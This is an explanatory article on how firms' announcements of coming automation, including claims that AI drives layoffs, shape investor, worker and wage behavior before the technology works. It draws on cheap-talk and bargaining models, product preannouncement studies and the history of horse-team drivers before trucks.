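# How firms' announcements of coming automation change behavior before the technology works

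## What is an announcement effect, and how can it be told from the effect of the technology?

An announcement effect is a change in behavior caused by the claim that a technology is coming, rather than by its use. A simple example is a shopper who puts off buying a television because a manufacturer has promised a better one next year. Even if the better set never reaches the shops, the seller of the old one has already lost a sale. Companies similarly tell investors, staff and the public that machines will soon do work that people do now, and some of these listeners act long before the machines can do it.

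Arguments about automation also often use the terms exposure and AI washing. Exposure is a measure of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. AI washing means attributing to AI job cuts that have other causes, or overstating what a company's AI can do. Fortune (2026) reported that the market research firm Forrester also applies the term to layoffs that companies make in premature anticipation of savings from AI. This broader definition blurs the useful distinction between a false explanation and a mistaken forecast. A company that cuts staff because it sincerely expects software to do their work next year is telling the truth when it gives that reason, though the forecast it relied on, possibly its own, may be wrong.

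### Forecasts, plans, threats and reports

A forecast is a prediction, while a plan is a statement about what the speaker will do, which outsiders can check against a date and a list of tasks. Fortune's figure that about 40% of employers expect to shrink their workforces as AI automates tasks is a forecast, and it does not commit any of them to doing so. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts layoff announcements, and the labor-data company Lightcast hold that a plan has to name the work that AI changes.

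A threat to automate is conditional: the employer will replace workers if they strike, unionize, or refuse an offer. If the threat works, the employer never has to carry it out, so the absence of machines afterwards doesn't show whether the threat mattered.

A report describes work that machines already do. When Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, laid off 4,000 people in February 2026, he wrote that the company's new "intelligence tools" had changed how it worked and that it now needed smaller teams. Anyone could test that statement the same week by asking the remaining staff what the tools did. According to LeadDev, many former employees thought his explanation was AI washing.

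Actual announcements tend to mix plans with forecasts. In 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs, send some corporate work to contractors abroad, and reorganize around AI with help from the consulting firm Accenture. This plan contained a forecast about AI. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reported that the union representing the staff saw the cuts as plain offshoring (moving work to another country) and accused the airline of using AI to "launder" them.

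### Three cases

Employers threatened to close or move plants long before AI. During a pay dispute or union drive, a manager may tell workers that the company could shift production to another state or abroad. The threat is about location rather than machines, but it works the same way in bargaining, because the employer wants these workers to know it can do without them.

A robotaxi is a car for hire that drives itself with no human driver on board. From the mid-2010s, carmakers and technology companies announced dates for its arrival, and several of those dates passed with no such service on the road. Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in some cities. Between those announcements and the start of service, investors, transport planners and people thinking of driving for a living had to make decisions.

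The layoffs that companies blamed on AI in 2025 and 2026 are the hardest to classify. By August 2026, Challenger had counted more than 180,000 job losses attributed to AI since May 2023 (The Irish Times, 2026). Unlike the robotaxi of 2016, the technology already does much of what companies say it does, especially in software development. A given layoff might result from a tool in daily use, from hopes for a future one, or from neither.

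### Who is listening

Investors can buy or sell a share within seconds of an announcement and reverse the trade the next morning. A rival can drop a competing project or speed it up. Employees can settle for a smaller raise, retrain or leave. A student can choose a different degree, but will need years to undo the choice if the forecast is wrong. Unions can trade pay for job security or demand a say over new machines. Lawmakers can write rules for a vehicle nobody sells yet, or withhold money from a railway because they expect self-driving cars to make it pointless.

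These people also differ in how well they can check an announcement. Employees are best placed to do so, since staff tend to know how much their employer uses AI, as David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, observed (2026). A seventeen-year-old choosing a course has almost nothing to go on except the claim. Those least able to check an announcement are often the ones whose decisions take longest to reverse.

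### When to believe a claim

Economists call communication cheap talk when it is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, the definition used in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987). *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) explains how such talk can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would be miserable in a job beyond her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. The listener therefore has to consider why the speaker would want to be believed.

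Most speakers fall between the two Sallys. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the speaker wants the listener to believe somewhat more than the truth. For example, a company may want its staff a little worried, so that they ask for less pay, but not so worried that they all leave. Let t be the share of a job that the company's software can really do, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The company knows t and wants workers to believe t + b, where b is the amount by which it would like them to overestimate t. Workers know b but not t, and want to guess t as accurately as possible.

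The company can't make precise claims credibly here, because workers would discount any number they heard and the company would inflate it to match, but it can make vague ones. Suppose the software can do some share of the job between 0 and 1, and the company wants workers to believe that share is higher than it is by b. The company can say only "a little" or "a lot", and workers guess the middle of the range each message covers. At the dividing line, a, the company must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred belief, a + b, lies halfway between the two guesses, a/2 and (1 + a)/2. Solving gives a = 1/2 − 2b. If b = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, and workers guess 0.15 on hearing "a little" and 0.65 on hearing "a lot". A company whose software can do a quarter of the job wants workers to believe 0.35, so it says "a little", because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. Once b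 reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and workers learn nothing from the messages.

So an executive may be somewhat credible when discussing retraining with staff whose skills the company needs, but not at all credible when negotiating with them.

A costly signal can make a company's claim credible if the cost would deter a company whose claim was false. One example is a contract to run driverless rides by a certain date, with a heavy penalty for failure. Layoffs are a poor signal of faith in AI, because a company that hired too many people a few years ago saves money by cutting them whether or not its software works. A company with no working software can therefore make the same cuts and the same claims about AI.

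Most corporate statements fall between proof and talk that carries no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as two ends of a continuum. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give an American example. Outsiders can partly verify what a public company reports in a Form 8-K, the filing companies use to tell investors about a major event, so lying there carries a heavy penalty. Earnings forecasts have a safe harbor, a legal protection for predictions that turn out wrong, so the penalty for lying is smaller. By the same reasoning, a report of work already automated deserves more belief than a plan, and a plan more than a forecast, provided the statement is specific enough to be false. A threat's credibility depends on whether the employer would still gain by carrying it out after workers refused to give in.

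### Announcing a product early

Formal economic work on early announcements developed around products, especially computers. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) studied goods that are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. The old standard's existing users, or installed base, give it an advantage because the first people to switch get a product that few others have. An early announcement weakens this advantage because some buyers who would have chosen the old standard wait for the new product. The old standard's base stops growing, and the new product may succeed where a surprise launch would have failed. The people who waited may be better off, but those who already own the old product are stranded, so the announcement could raise or lower overall welfare.

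The US Department of Justice accused IBM of announcing its System/360 computers prematurely in the 1960s to hurt competitors. Fisher and colleagues defended the practice in 1983, arguing that truthful advance news can only help competition and that a company that lied would ruin its own reputation. Farrell and Saloner's model shows how even a truthful announcement can do harm. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) examines false ones. In its model, a company knows whether its coming product is good, and consumers must buy the old one now or wait. If this happens only once, the company always wants them to wait, so they learn nothing from its announcement. If it happens twice, a reputation for honesty is useful the second time, especially to companies likely to have a good product then. Those companies admit to a weak product,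 while less inventive ones bluff. Reputation therefore deters only some companies from lying. It is a weaker deterrent still for a forecast of automation ten years out, because the executive who made it may not be around to answer for it.

Firms can also use announcements to deter rivals. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) modeled vaporware, a product that a firm announces and ships late or never, as a way to discourage competitors from developing their own. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* reaches a similar conclusion for an incumbent that is unsure whether the new market exists. Only about half of the 123 software products that Bayus and colleagues tracked from 1985 to 1995 shipped within three months of the announced date. But engineers tend to be optimistic about schedules, so outsiders can't easily tell a sincere promise from a strategic one.

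Dranove and Gandal (2003), in *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War*, studied the effect of one early announcement. In September 1997 the American retailer Circuit City announced DIVX, a pay-per-view rival to the new DVD format, about a year before players went on sale nationally. After controlling for price, season and the supply of films, they estimated that sales of DVD players from September to December were about 20% lower than they otherwise would have been. Sales did not drop this way when DIVX reached stores a year later, though the figures by then included DIVX players, and they did not surge when DIVX collapsed in 1999. This suggests that the announcement affected DVD sales more than the product did. The evidence is thin, though, because the estimate covers only four months and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. DVD sales had also been sluggish that summer, possibly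 because of rumors about DIVX. Dranove and Gandal could not tell whether Circuit City was bluffing or just optimistic.

A company that announces automation can gain more than delayed purchases. If investors believe the announcement, capital gets cheaper. If workers believe it, they ask for less, and if lawmakers do, they may write rules that suit the company. The company also gets a flattering explanation for job cuts. The Daily Upside reported that in a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than financial trouble. The figure is rough, since Resume.org sells services to job seekers and hiring managers do not always know why their company is cutting. But *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has an interest in AI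 looking powerful, has also said that some companies blame it for unrelated layoffs.

### The problem of proof

Claims about AI multiplied after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as the technology improved and interest rates rose. Higher rates hurt companies that had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. In Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, the Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder names that over-hiring as a major cause of recent cuts, and the economist Martha Gimbel says some firms may prefer to credit AI because blaming tariffs could annoy politicians.

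Some notation makes the difficulty plain. Let Y be an outcome such as hiring in one occupation, which depends on whether people have heard the claim, whether employers use the technology, and whether times are good or bad. A researcher sees only the total change, which has three parts:

- the announcement effect: Y(claim, no use, good times) − Y(no claim, no use, good times)
- the effect of the technology: Y(claim, use, good times) − Y(claim, no use, good times)
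- the effect of business conditions: Y(claim, use, bad times) − Y(claim, use, good times)

Nobody observes the worlds in the middle. DIVX was a lucky case because for most of a year there was nothing to use.

Researchers often use exposure to a technology as a proxy for the technology itself. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparison of the tasks language models could speed up and the tasks people used Claude for at work. The models could in theory double the speed of 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while actual use of Claude covered 33%. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) points out that a record of use does not establish that a worker relies on the tool, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) warns against interpreting use as displacement. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods of measuring exposure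 often reached contradictory conclusions.

Announcement effects are even harder to isolate because the occupations with high exposure scores also get the most frightening headlines. Anthropic's researchers found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022, a result that was barely statistically significant. Employers using AI could have caused that drop, but so could employers waiting to see what AI will do, or young people who had read that they should avoid those occupations.

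Comparing places or people that heard more about a coming technology with those that heard less removes whatever affects everyone equally, such as interest rates. It fails if the people who heard more also differ in other ways, and it misses any effect the announcement had on everyone. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. It compares Chinese firms that had long talked about AI more than they invested in it with others in their industries, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The first group's score for AI rhetoric rose by 0.385 relative to the others and its score for real investment fell by 0.215, which the paper takes as clear causal evidence of AI washing. But ChatGPT brought both better technology and more attention to AI, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

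Experiments that randomize information separate the effect of an announcement from the effect of the technology. A researcher shows a forecast of automation to a random half of a group, then asks everyone about pay, training or voting. Because the half is chosen at random, any difference between the two halves comes from the forecast. The method cannot show how people act years later with their own money at stake, or how employers and unions would respond to one another once everyone had heard the same news. Most participants have also heard similar forecasts before, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing another one.

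An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return one would expect without it. It measures only investors' beliefs, and announcements rarely contain just one piece of news. When Circuit City demonstrated a DIVX prototype in January 1998, it also disclosed that stores would not have the product nationwide until the fall and that a struggling manufacturer would build it. Its shares fell 0.35% over three days, and no one can tell from that drop which item investors disliked.

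A final method is to date the announcement, the reaction and the arrival of the working technology. If people changed their behavior in 2017 because of a vehicle that did not run until years later, using the vehicle cannot have caused the change. The method is most useful where the technology came late or never, so it works well for robotaxis but poorly for AI since 2022. Even when the order is clear, it does not show what the same people would have done without the announcement.

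## Can the threat of automation lower pay when nothing has been automated?

In the standard economic account of wage bargaining it can, because pay depends partly on what each side could do without the other. A worker will turn down any wage below her outside option, meaning what she would get if she and the employer failed to agree, such as the pay in another job or unemployment benefit. An employer will refuse any wage that leaves it worse off than its own outside option. Between those limits lies a range of wages that would suit both. Economists usually pick one with a rule that comes from the mathematician John Nash, under which the two sides divide the gain from agreeing in fixed shares:

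wage = worker's outside option + bargaining share × (output − worker's outside option − employer's outside option)

Suppose a machine operator adds 100 a day to her employer's revenue and could earn 60 elsewhere. Without her, the employer would earn nothing from the job, so the gain from agreeing is 100 − 60 − 0 = 40. The two bargain equally well and split this gain in half. She gets 60 plus half of 40, which is 80, and the employer keeps 20.

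Then the employer finds a machine that could do the job, though badly, for a profit of 15 a day after its costs. The gain from agreeing shrinks to 25 and the wage falls to 72.5. The employer now keeps 27.5, more than the 15 it would make with the machine, so it never buys the machine. The same operator makes the same goods, but her pay is 7.5 lower. This loss is a threat effect, meaning that it comes from the employer's option to replace her even though the employer never uses it. A plant abroad that could earn the same 15 would lower her pay by the same amount.

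The machine lowers pay most when it is almost good enough to use. Each extra 1 of profit it could earn takes 0.5 off the wage, until at 40 the wage reaches 60 and the operator gains nothing by staying. If the machine could earn more than that, the firm would replace the operator. The loss is smaller for workers with less bargaining power, because they earn little more than they could elsewhere and so have less to lose. With a share of 0.2, the operator would have earned 68 before the machine and 65 after it, a loss of 3.

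All of this assumes the employer can still find operators. If fear of the machine keeps people out of the occupation, pay may rise instead.

### Calling the bluff

Operators seldom know whether the machine works. If they think there is a 50% chance it does, they will treat it as worth 7.5 to the employer, and the formula gives a wage of 76.25. An employer with no working machine then saves 3.75 a day on each operator only because the operators are unsure.

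The operators could refuse to settle until the employer shows them the machine. If it works, their pay falls to 72.5, and if it doesn't, their pay returns to 80. The average of the two is 76.25, the same as they would get by settling without proof. Demanding proof therefore gains them nothing on average, and they lose if they have to strike to get it. They should demand it only when the employer asks for a bigger pay cut than their own doubts justify, for example by offering 72.5 as if the machine were certain to work.

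An employer with a working machine would save 3.75 per operator by demonstrating it, so if a demonstration would be easy and none comes, the operators should lower the odds they put on its having one. A bare announcement should not shift those odds much, because an employer can make one without having a machine. News that a rival's factory runs on such machines may shift them more. It raises the odds for every employer in the trade, including those that have never looked into buying one.

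Now suppose the machine does work and the operator still insists on 80. Paying her leaves the employer 20, while the machine would bring in 15, so the employer would do better to keep her. Bargaining theorists disagree about whether the threat of replacement has any force at that point. The Nash formula suits negotiations that might break down for good, since each side then has to consider how it would fare without the other. If both sides instead expect to keep talking until they agree, an option that neither would take should not matter, and the wage stays at 80 unless the machine is worth more than the 20 the employer already gets. A machine worth 25 would cut the wage to 75. In 2008 the economists Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom made a similar argument that unemployment affects pay much less than the Nash formula implies, because neither side really means to walk away.

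Employers sometimes carry out the threat. An employer with a machine worth 15 prefers it to any operator who costs more than 85, so a legal minimum of 90 would put the operator out of work. Fortune reported in March 2026 that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had found that minimum wage increases sped up the adoption of industrial robots in American factories. Their finding suggests that firms weigh robots against wages, though it concerns robots that firms bought rather than ones they could have bought.

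### The threat across a whole economy

The operator's employer came across its machine by luck. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024), Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, model a US economy in which firms decide when to automate. They start from the standard theory of job search, in which firms advertise vacancies, people look for work, and both spend time and money before they meet. In the usual version, anyone can open a vacancy for just the cost of advertising it, so firms keep opening them until an extra one is worth nothing. An employer that fails to agree with a worker is then left with a vacancy worth nothing, like the operator's employer before the machine. Leduc and Liu add a cost of creating a vacancy, which makes an empty position worth something to the firm that has one.

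Each quarter, a firm whose position stayed empty finds out what it would cost to automate it. The model draws this cost at random, and the firm buys a robot if the cost falls below a threshold:

threshold = value of a robot in the position − value of the empty position

In a made-up example, a robot would be worth 3 over its life and the empty position is worth 1, so the firm automates whenever the cost is below 2. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, that happens a fifth of the time. A firm that draws a higher cost advertises for a worker, and if nobody takes the job, it draws a new cost the next quarter.

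In Leduc and Liu's model, the chance that automating will be cheap later makes an unfilled position more valuable today. They call that value the firm's reservation value. It is the firm's outside option in wage bargaining, so the firm will not hire anyone on terms that leave it with less. Under the Nash bargaining formula, a higher reservation value means a lower wage, so the threat of automation holds back pay even at a firm that has just drawn a cost too high to automate. The threat also leads firms to offer more jobs, since a position that no person fills may still be automated.

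The threat also grows in booms. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu 2020), an earlier draft of the article, assumes that a robot makes 1 unit of output a quarter and costs 0.98 to run. A 1% rise in productivity then raises the robot's profit by half, from 0.02 to 0.03. This makes robots much more attractive in good times, when low unemployment would otherwise let workers push for higher pay. The thin profit margin is an assumption, though, and with a larger one the same boom would raise profit by a smaller proportion.

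Leduc and Liu wanted to explain why unemployment and vacancies move so much over the business cycle while pay moves so little. In the standard model, wages absorb most of the gains from a boom, so firms have little reason to hire many more people. In US data from 1985 to 2018, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people was about 39 times as volatile as real wages. Their 2020 model matched that figure, but when they held the chance of automation at its long-run average, this relative volatility fell by about 76%, to under 10. In the February 2023 version of *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, the drop was only 36%, about half as large.

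In the 2020 draft of Leduc and Liu's model, robots and workers were perfect substitutes. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Online Appendix*, instead treat the goods they make as imperfect substitutes, so extra robot output makes workers' output relatively scarce and raises its price. In one variant in the appendix, where new robots start producing a quarter late, an improvement in robots raises wages slightly. Leduc and Liu accordingly claim in the published article that the threat dampens wage movements, which is weaker than claiming that it cuts pay.

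The 2020 draft estimated that automation between 2013 and 2018 lowered cumulative real wage growth by roughly 10% and the unemployment rate by an average of about 2.5 percentage points. In *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), a short San Francisco Fed letter explaining their findings to the public, Leduc and Liu also estimated the effect on the labor share, the portion of national income that goes to workers. It fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018, and they estimated that it would have ended at around 59.5% if the degree of automation had stayed at its average. That would make automation responsible for half the fall, but both sets of estimates come from the model that gave automation the larger role.

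None of these figures measures the effect of a threat in a world without robots. Holding the chance of automation at its average leaves robots in the model, and they make about 24% of output in the long run in the 2020 draft. It removes the fluctuations in the threat, along with the productivity gains from robots that firms installed. Leduc and Liu also infer the threat from wages, vacancies, unemployment and productivity, without observing any worker who feared replacement. They acknowledge in the draft that an option to move work abroad could weaken workers in the same way, and in the letter they mention shrinking unions and noncompete clauses as other possible reasons workers lost ground.

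Weaker bargaining power alone did not reproduce the main model's results. When Leduc and Liu held the chance of automation fixed and halved workers' bargaining share, wages rose in a boom that made them dip in the main model, and unemployment moved much less. When they let firms automate filled jobs instead of empty positions, the model fit the data considerably worse, because unemployment and vacancies rose together. Their evidence therefore applies more to the terms on which firms hire than to a manager telling current staff that a machine may take over their work.

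### Looking for the threat in pay data

Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, looked for the effect in individual workers' pay. He combined the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, with an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. Workers in more automatable occupations earned less, especially in labor markets with stronger unions, and experience in a threatened occupation added less to pay. According to Leduc and Liu, who cite a 2018 version as support for their model, Arnoud used 2013 survey data, controlled for workers' observable characteristics, and took his index from the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne.

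The bargaining formula predicts the union result, since the operator with a share of one half lost 7.5 because of the machine and the one with a share of 0.2 lost only 3. The result for experience also makes sense, because if an occupation may not last, fewer other employers will pay for what a worker has learned in it, so her outside option grows more slowly as she gets better at the job.

Real automation could produce the same patterns. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) show in theory that firms tend to automate tasks in which workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, because replacing those workers saves the most money. Unionized jobs often carry such rents. If firms automate these jobs first, average pay in the exposed occupations drops most where unions were strong, even if no workers accepted lower pay because of a threat. Strong unions may also shift the losses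 onto new workers. Huetsch compared US labor markets with low and high unionization since 1980 and found that in routine manual occupations, young workers' pay fell by an additional 9% relative to the average in the highly unionized markets.

Arnoud's data cannot settle this, because a household survey does not record whether the respondent's employer has automated. He had planned a cleaner test. According to *Automation threat and wage bargaining*, a description of a 2018 grant from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, he would use British records linking workers to their employers to study vulnerable occupations in firms that had yet to automate. Lower pay in those firms would be much harder to attribute to machines already in use, though machines at other firms could still have reduced these workers' chances of finding another job.

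### A threat, or just weak demand?

Frey and Osborne built their index by judging 70 occupations with the help of machine learning researchers, then training an algorithm to score about 630 others from descriptions of the work. Many occupations with high scores, such as clerical and machine-operating jobs, had been losing work to computers and imports for decades, so their pay could lag because employers wanted fewer of these workers. The scores first appeared in September 2013, so hardly anyone in that year's survey could have bargained with them in mind. The index is based on what researchers thought a machine could do, which may have been quite different from what workers and employers believed.

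Suppose other factories cut back on operators, so the operator's best alternative drops from 60 to 50, while her own employer has no machine and no prospect of one. Her wage is then 50 plus half of 50, or 75. That is close to the 72.5 she would get under a threat of automation, so a researcher who knew only her occupation and pay could not tell whether a threat or a worse alternative had lowered it.

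Job numbers might help distinguish the threat of automation from weak demand as a cause of low pay. Weak demand lowers both pay and hiring, whereas in Leduc and Liu's model the option to automate holds back pay while firms open more vacancies. Their 2023 version includes a test along these lines on 15 US industries from 2001 to 2019. When computer equipment got cheaper, industries in which the consulting firm McKinsey rated more of the work as automatable saw larger rises in vacancies and larger falls in unemployment, even after controls for unionization and offshoring. This counts against a simple weak-demand explanation. However, the test does not cover pay, and cheaper computers may have made those industries grow for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

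The choice of exposure measure matters for pay too, because an index that combines uses of AI that automate work with uses that assist workers could completely hide a threat effect. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* finds that a 1% increase in US workers' total exposure to AI is associated with hourly wages about 0.5% higher. When the think tank's researchers separated the two kinds of use, the same increase was associated with wages 2.3% lower for automating uses and 2.5% higher for assisting uses.

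### Robots and employer power in Germany

One way around the problem is to measure how much of a worker's contribution the employer keeps. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) estimated wage markdowns in German manufacturing, measured as what a worker adds to revenue divided by what she earns. A ratio of 1 means that she gets everything she adds, and a higher ratio means that the employer keeps more. Weak demand lowers both her contribution and her pay, so it need not change the ratio, while an increase in the employer's power over wages should raise it.

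Using plant surveys from 1997 to 2018, Byambasuren estimated an average markdown of 1.27, meaning that workers received about 79 cents of each extra euro they brought in. At the median plant, they received 89 cents. Workers doing routine tasks, the kind robots most easily take over, received an average of 77 cents, compared with 62 for nonroutine mental work and 50 for nonroutine manual work. Routine workers therefore had more pay to lose relative to what they brought in.

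In the main analysis, Byambasuren measured the threat by assigning the growth in Germany's stock of car-industry robots to districts according to how many car workers each had. Local booms could raise both robot purchases and pay, so the study used robot growth in six other European countries to isolate the part of Germany's growth that did not come from German conditions. Only about 7% of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018, so most plants in an exposed district had none.

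Exposure to robots increased employers' power over routine workers in East Germany, where unions are weaker and workers are reluctant to move away for a better job. Across Germany, one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 0.01% higher pay and 0.26% lower employment for routine manufacturing workers, but neither figure was distinguishable from zero. There is therefore no sign of a general pay cut, though an employer's share of what workers produce can also grow when they produce more and their pay does not keep up.

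The measure of threat counts robots that companies installed, and those robots could widen the markdown without any threat by making people at the next stage of production more productive. Byambasuren studied districts rather than single firms because threats and actual use are hard to separate at firms that already have robots. But the districts include those firms, which are probably larger than average and so may employ far more than 7% of the workers.

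The German result also seems to contradict Arnoud, who found a larger effect where unions were stronger. The two studies measure different things in different countries, but the bargaining formula may reconcile them. A strong union raises workers' share of the gain, so the threat of a machine lowers their pay more. It may also win a say over whether the employer can use the machine. If it could rule out the machine altogether, the employer would lose its outside option and the operator's wage would return to 80. American unions bargain mostly over pay and conditions, while many German plants have works councils, elected bodies that take part in day-to-day management decisions and cover more workers in the West than in the East. In Byambasuren's model, unions for different groups bargain separately, so routine workers cannot rely on colleagues whom the firm would struggle to replace.

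## Can the expectation of automation raise pay instead?

The expectation of automation can raise pay if it discourages new people from entering an occupation. The machine operator in the bargaining example already had her job, so her employer only had to stop her from leaving. But operators retire, and an employer that wants to replace them must recruit people who have heard the same forecasts and could learn another trade. Some of these people will take the job only for higher pay.

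In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) use the term "obsolescence rent" for the extra pay needed to draw people into an occupation that may soon disappear. They use "anticipatory dread" for the period when workers expect an occupation to collapse but it has not yet done so. In their argument, pay rises without any bargaining, because employers compete for workers and fewer people want the job.

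### What would make someone join?

Suppose a young man is choosing between two jobs and will spend two periods, of perhaps twenty years each, in whichever he picks. One job pays 50 in each period. In the other, there is a 30% chance that machines will cut the pay to 20 by the second period, and otherwise the pay will stay as it is. He cannot switch later. If he cares only about his total earnings and ignores interest, he will take the risky job when

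pay now + 0.7 × pay now + 0.3 × 20 ≥ 50 + 50

The wage works out to about 55.3 a period, so the rent is 5.3. On average, the worker earns no more than he would in the safe job, because he earns 55.3 now and can expect 44.7 later, for the same total of 100. If the machines never come, he ends up 10.6 ahead of the safe job, and if they do, he ends up 24.7 behind. A cautious worker would want more than 55.3, because this calculation doesn't account for his dislike of risk.

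If the machines have not arrived when an older worker with one period left chooses a job, this one pays her 55.3, compared with 50 elsewhere, and she will retire before the machines can hurt her. The extra pay is barely enough to persuade the young man, but for her it is all gain, so she takes the job if she can.

The rent depends on the young man being stuck. If he could go back to a job paying 50 as soon as the machines arrived, he would lose nothing by their arrival. Then 1.7 × pay + 0.3 × 50 = 100, which gives a pay of exactly 50, with no premium. If only half of all workers get a chance to switch, entrants need about 53.3. That figure allows for the chance that someone who starts elsewhere can move in later and collect the rent without the risk. The rent should therefore be close to zero in an occupation that people can learn in a week and leave in a day, however alarming the forecasts,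 but it could be large in one that takes years to learn and teaches skills of little use elsewhere.

### Why jobs disappear in two steps

The model in *Obsolescence Rents* adds employers to this choice. A new generation starts work in each period and stays for two. People differ in how much they dislike the occupation, and the more of them work in it, the less each one earns. Someone whose dislike is equivalent to losing d in each period enters if

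(pay now − d) + δ × (expected pay next period − d) > 0

Here δ is the weight people put on the future, and the model sets pay elsewhere to zero. The technology arrives at a constant hazard, meaning that as long as it hasn't arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next period stays the same. The young man's calculation is the case where that chance is 30%, δ is 1, and nobody prefers one job to the other.

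Before anyone sees a threat, employment is at its highest and pay is at an ordinary level. Once people begin to fear automation, employers want just as many workers as before, but fewer young people sign up at any given pay. The occupation shrinks until workers are scarce enough for their pay to cover the rent, which is the extra pay that compensates them for the risk of automation. Suppose 500 people did the job at a pay of 50, and pay drops by 1 for every 10 extra workers. The fear then cuts their number to about 447 and raises pay to 55.3 before any machine has replaced a worker.

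When the technology arrives, employers want far fewer workers, and employment falls a second time. Pay immediately drops to its lowest point because workers who joined before the shock and cannot leave compete for the remaining work. It recovers somewhat as they retire but stays below its original level, because employers can fill the few jobs left with the people who mind the work least and will accept lower pay.

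When the expectation of automation lowers employment and raises pay before the technology arrives, comparing the last years before its arrival with the first years after it understates the loss of jobs and overstates the loss of pay.

The model also predicts that some older workers will join the threatened occupation for the first time, attracted by the rent. Any occupation that stops recruiting gets older, and economists often explain aging workforces by saying that young people stop joining while older workers stay because their skills are worth little elsewhere. That explanation does not account for older people joining. When most but not all workers can change jobs in mid-career, the model allows the occupation to have even more older workers during dread than before the threat appeared.

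The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone agrees on the odds of automation. In practice, the people who enter a threatened occupation will mostly be those who think the threat is remote. If there are enough of them to fill the vacancies, pay need not rise.

### Horse-team drivers before the truck

Teamsters drove the horses that pulled freight wagons through American cities. In 1895 Thomas Edison predicted that motor vehicles would replace the horses, and the first commercial truck was sold in 1897. Yet by 1910 Americans had registered only about 10,000 trucks, against almost 460,000 cars, and it was still unclear whether trucks would run on gasoline or electricity. A 1913 *Scientific American* article estimated that a dollar would move a half-ton or two-ton load further by horse than by gasoline truck. Cavounidis and colleagues found 11 articles about motor trucks in the magazine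 from 1901 to 1910 and 96 from 1911 to 1920. The First World War proved that trucks worked, and the army sold off its surplus trucks. Truck registrations rose by almost 300,000 between 1918 and 1919. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore place anticipatory dread between about 1910 and 1919, and the shock just after the war.

They recounted teamsters from the original census records because the census had not classified them consistently. Their count compares with the official one as follows.

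| Year | Teamsters, recounted | Teamsters, official | Share of employed men (recounted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 361,308 | 1.75% |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 443,735 | 1.38% |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 419,450 | 1.07% |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 111,178 | 0.47% |

Both counts show the two steps, but they differ on the size of the earlier one. Employment fell by 17% in the 1910s according to the recount, and by about 5% according to the official figures. Expectations were also not the only cause of the drop, because trucks must already have been doing some of the teamsters' work. Americans had 250,000 trucks by 1916 and over a million by the 1920 census.

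The ages of the men who entered and left the trade are better evidence. Cavounidis and colleagues linked individual men's records from one census to the next and estimated, for each age, how likely men in other jobs were to become teamsters and how likely teamsters were to remain in the trade. In the 1910s, men who had been 20 in 1910 entered at about 66% of the rate for men that age in the 1900s, and teamsters of that age stayed at about 80% of the 1900s rate. Among the oldest men, both entry and staying rose above their 1900s rates. Laborers, whose occupation did not collapse, showed no comparable pattern, so the war and a general reluctance to change jobs are unlikely explanations. In the 1920s, when trucks were on the streets, entry and staying fell below their 1900s rates at every age.

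Younger and older men who left also moved into different jobs. Almost 13% of the men aged 26 to 35 who gave up driving horses during the 1920s became truck or tractor drivers. Among those aged 56 to 65, only 5% did, and far more of them became laborers or farmers.

The evidence on pay is thinner. Cavounidis and colleagues used union pay scales published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics for drivers of two-horse teams in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco from 1913 to 1931. They compared these with the scales of trades that had paid similar wages in the 1890s, such as painters and hod carriers. By 1919, teamsters' relative pay had risen 8.1% above its 1913–16 level, a marginally significant increase. It fell 19.8% the next year and did not recover.

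The model predicts this pattern, but pay rose only after 1917, about seven years into the supposed period of dread, and the rise coincided with a war that required a great deal of hauling. Cavounidis and colleagues reply that rail tonnage was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, so freight in general was not booming. This weakens the wartime explanation but does not rule it out, because railways and city streets did not carry the same loads. Fewer than 30% of teamsters belonged to the main union, and the union scales do not show what the rest earned. The bureau also collected no data on teamster pay from 1901 to 1912, so it is unknown whether pay changed when the dread began.

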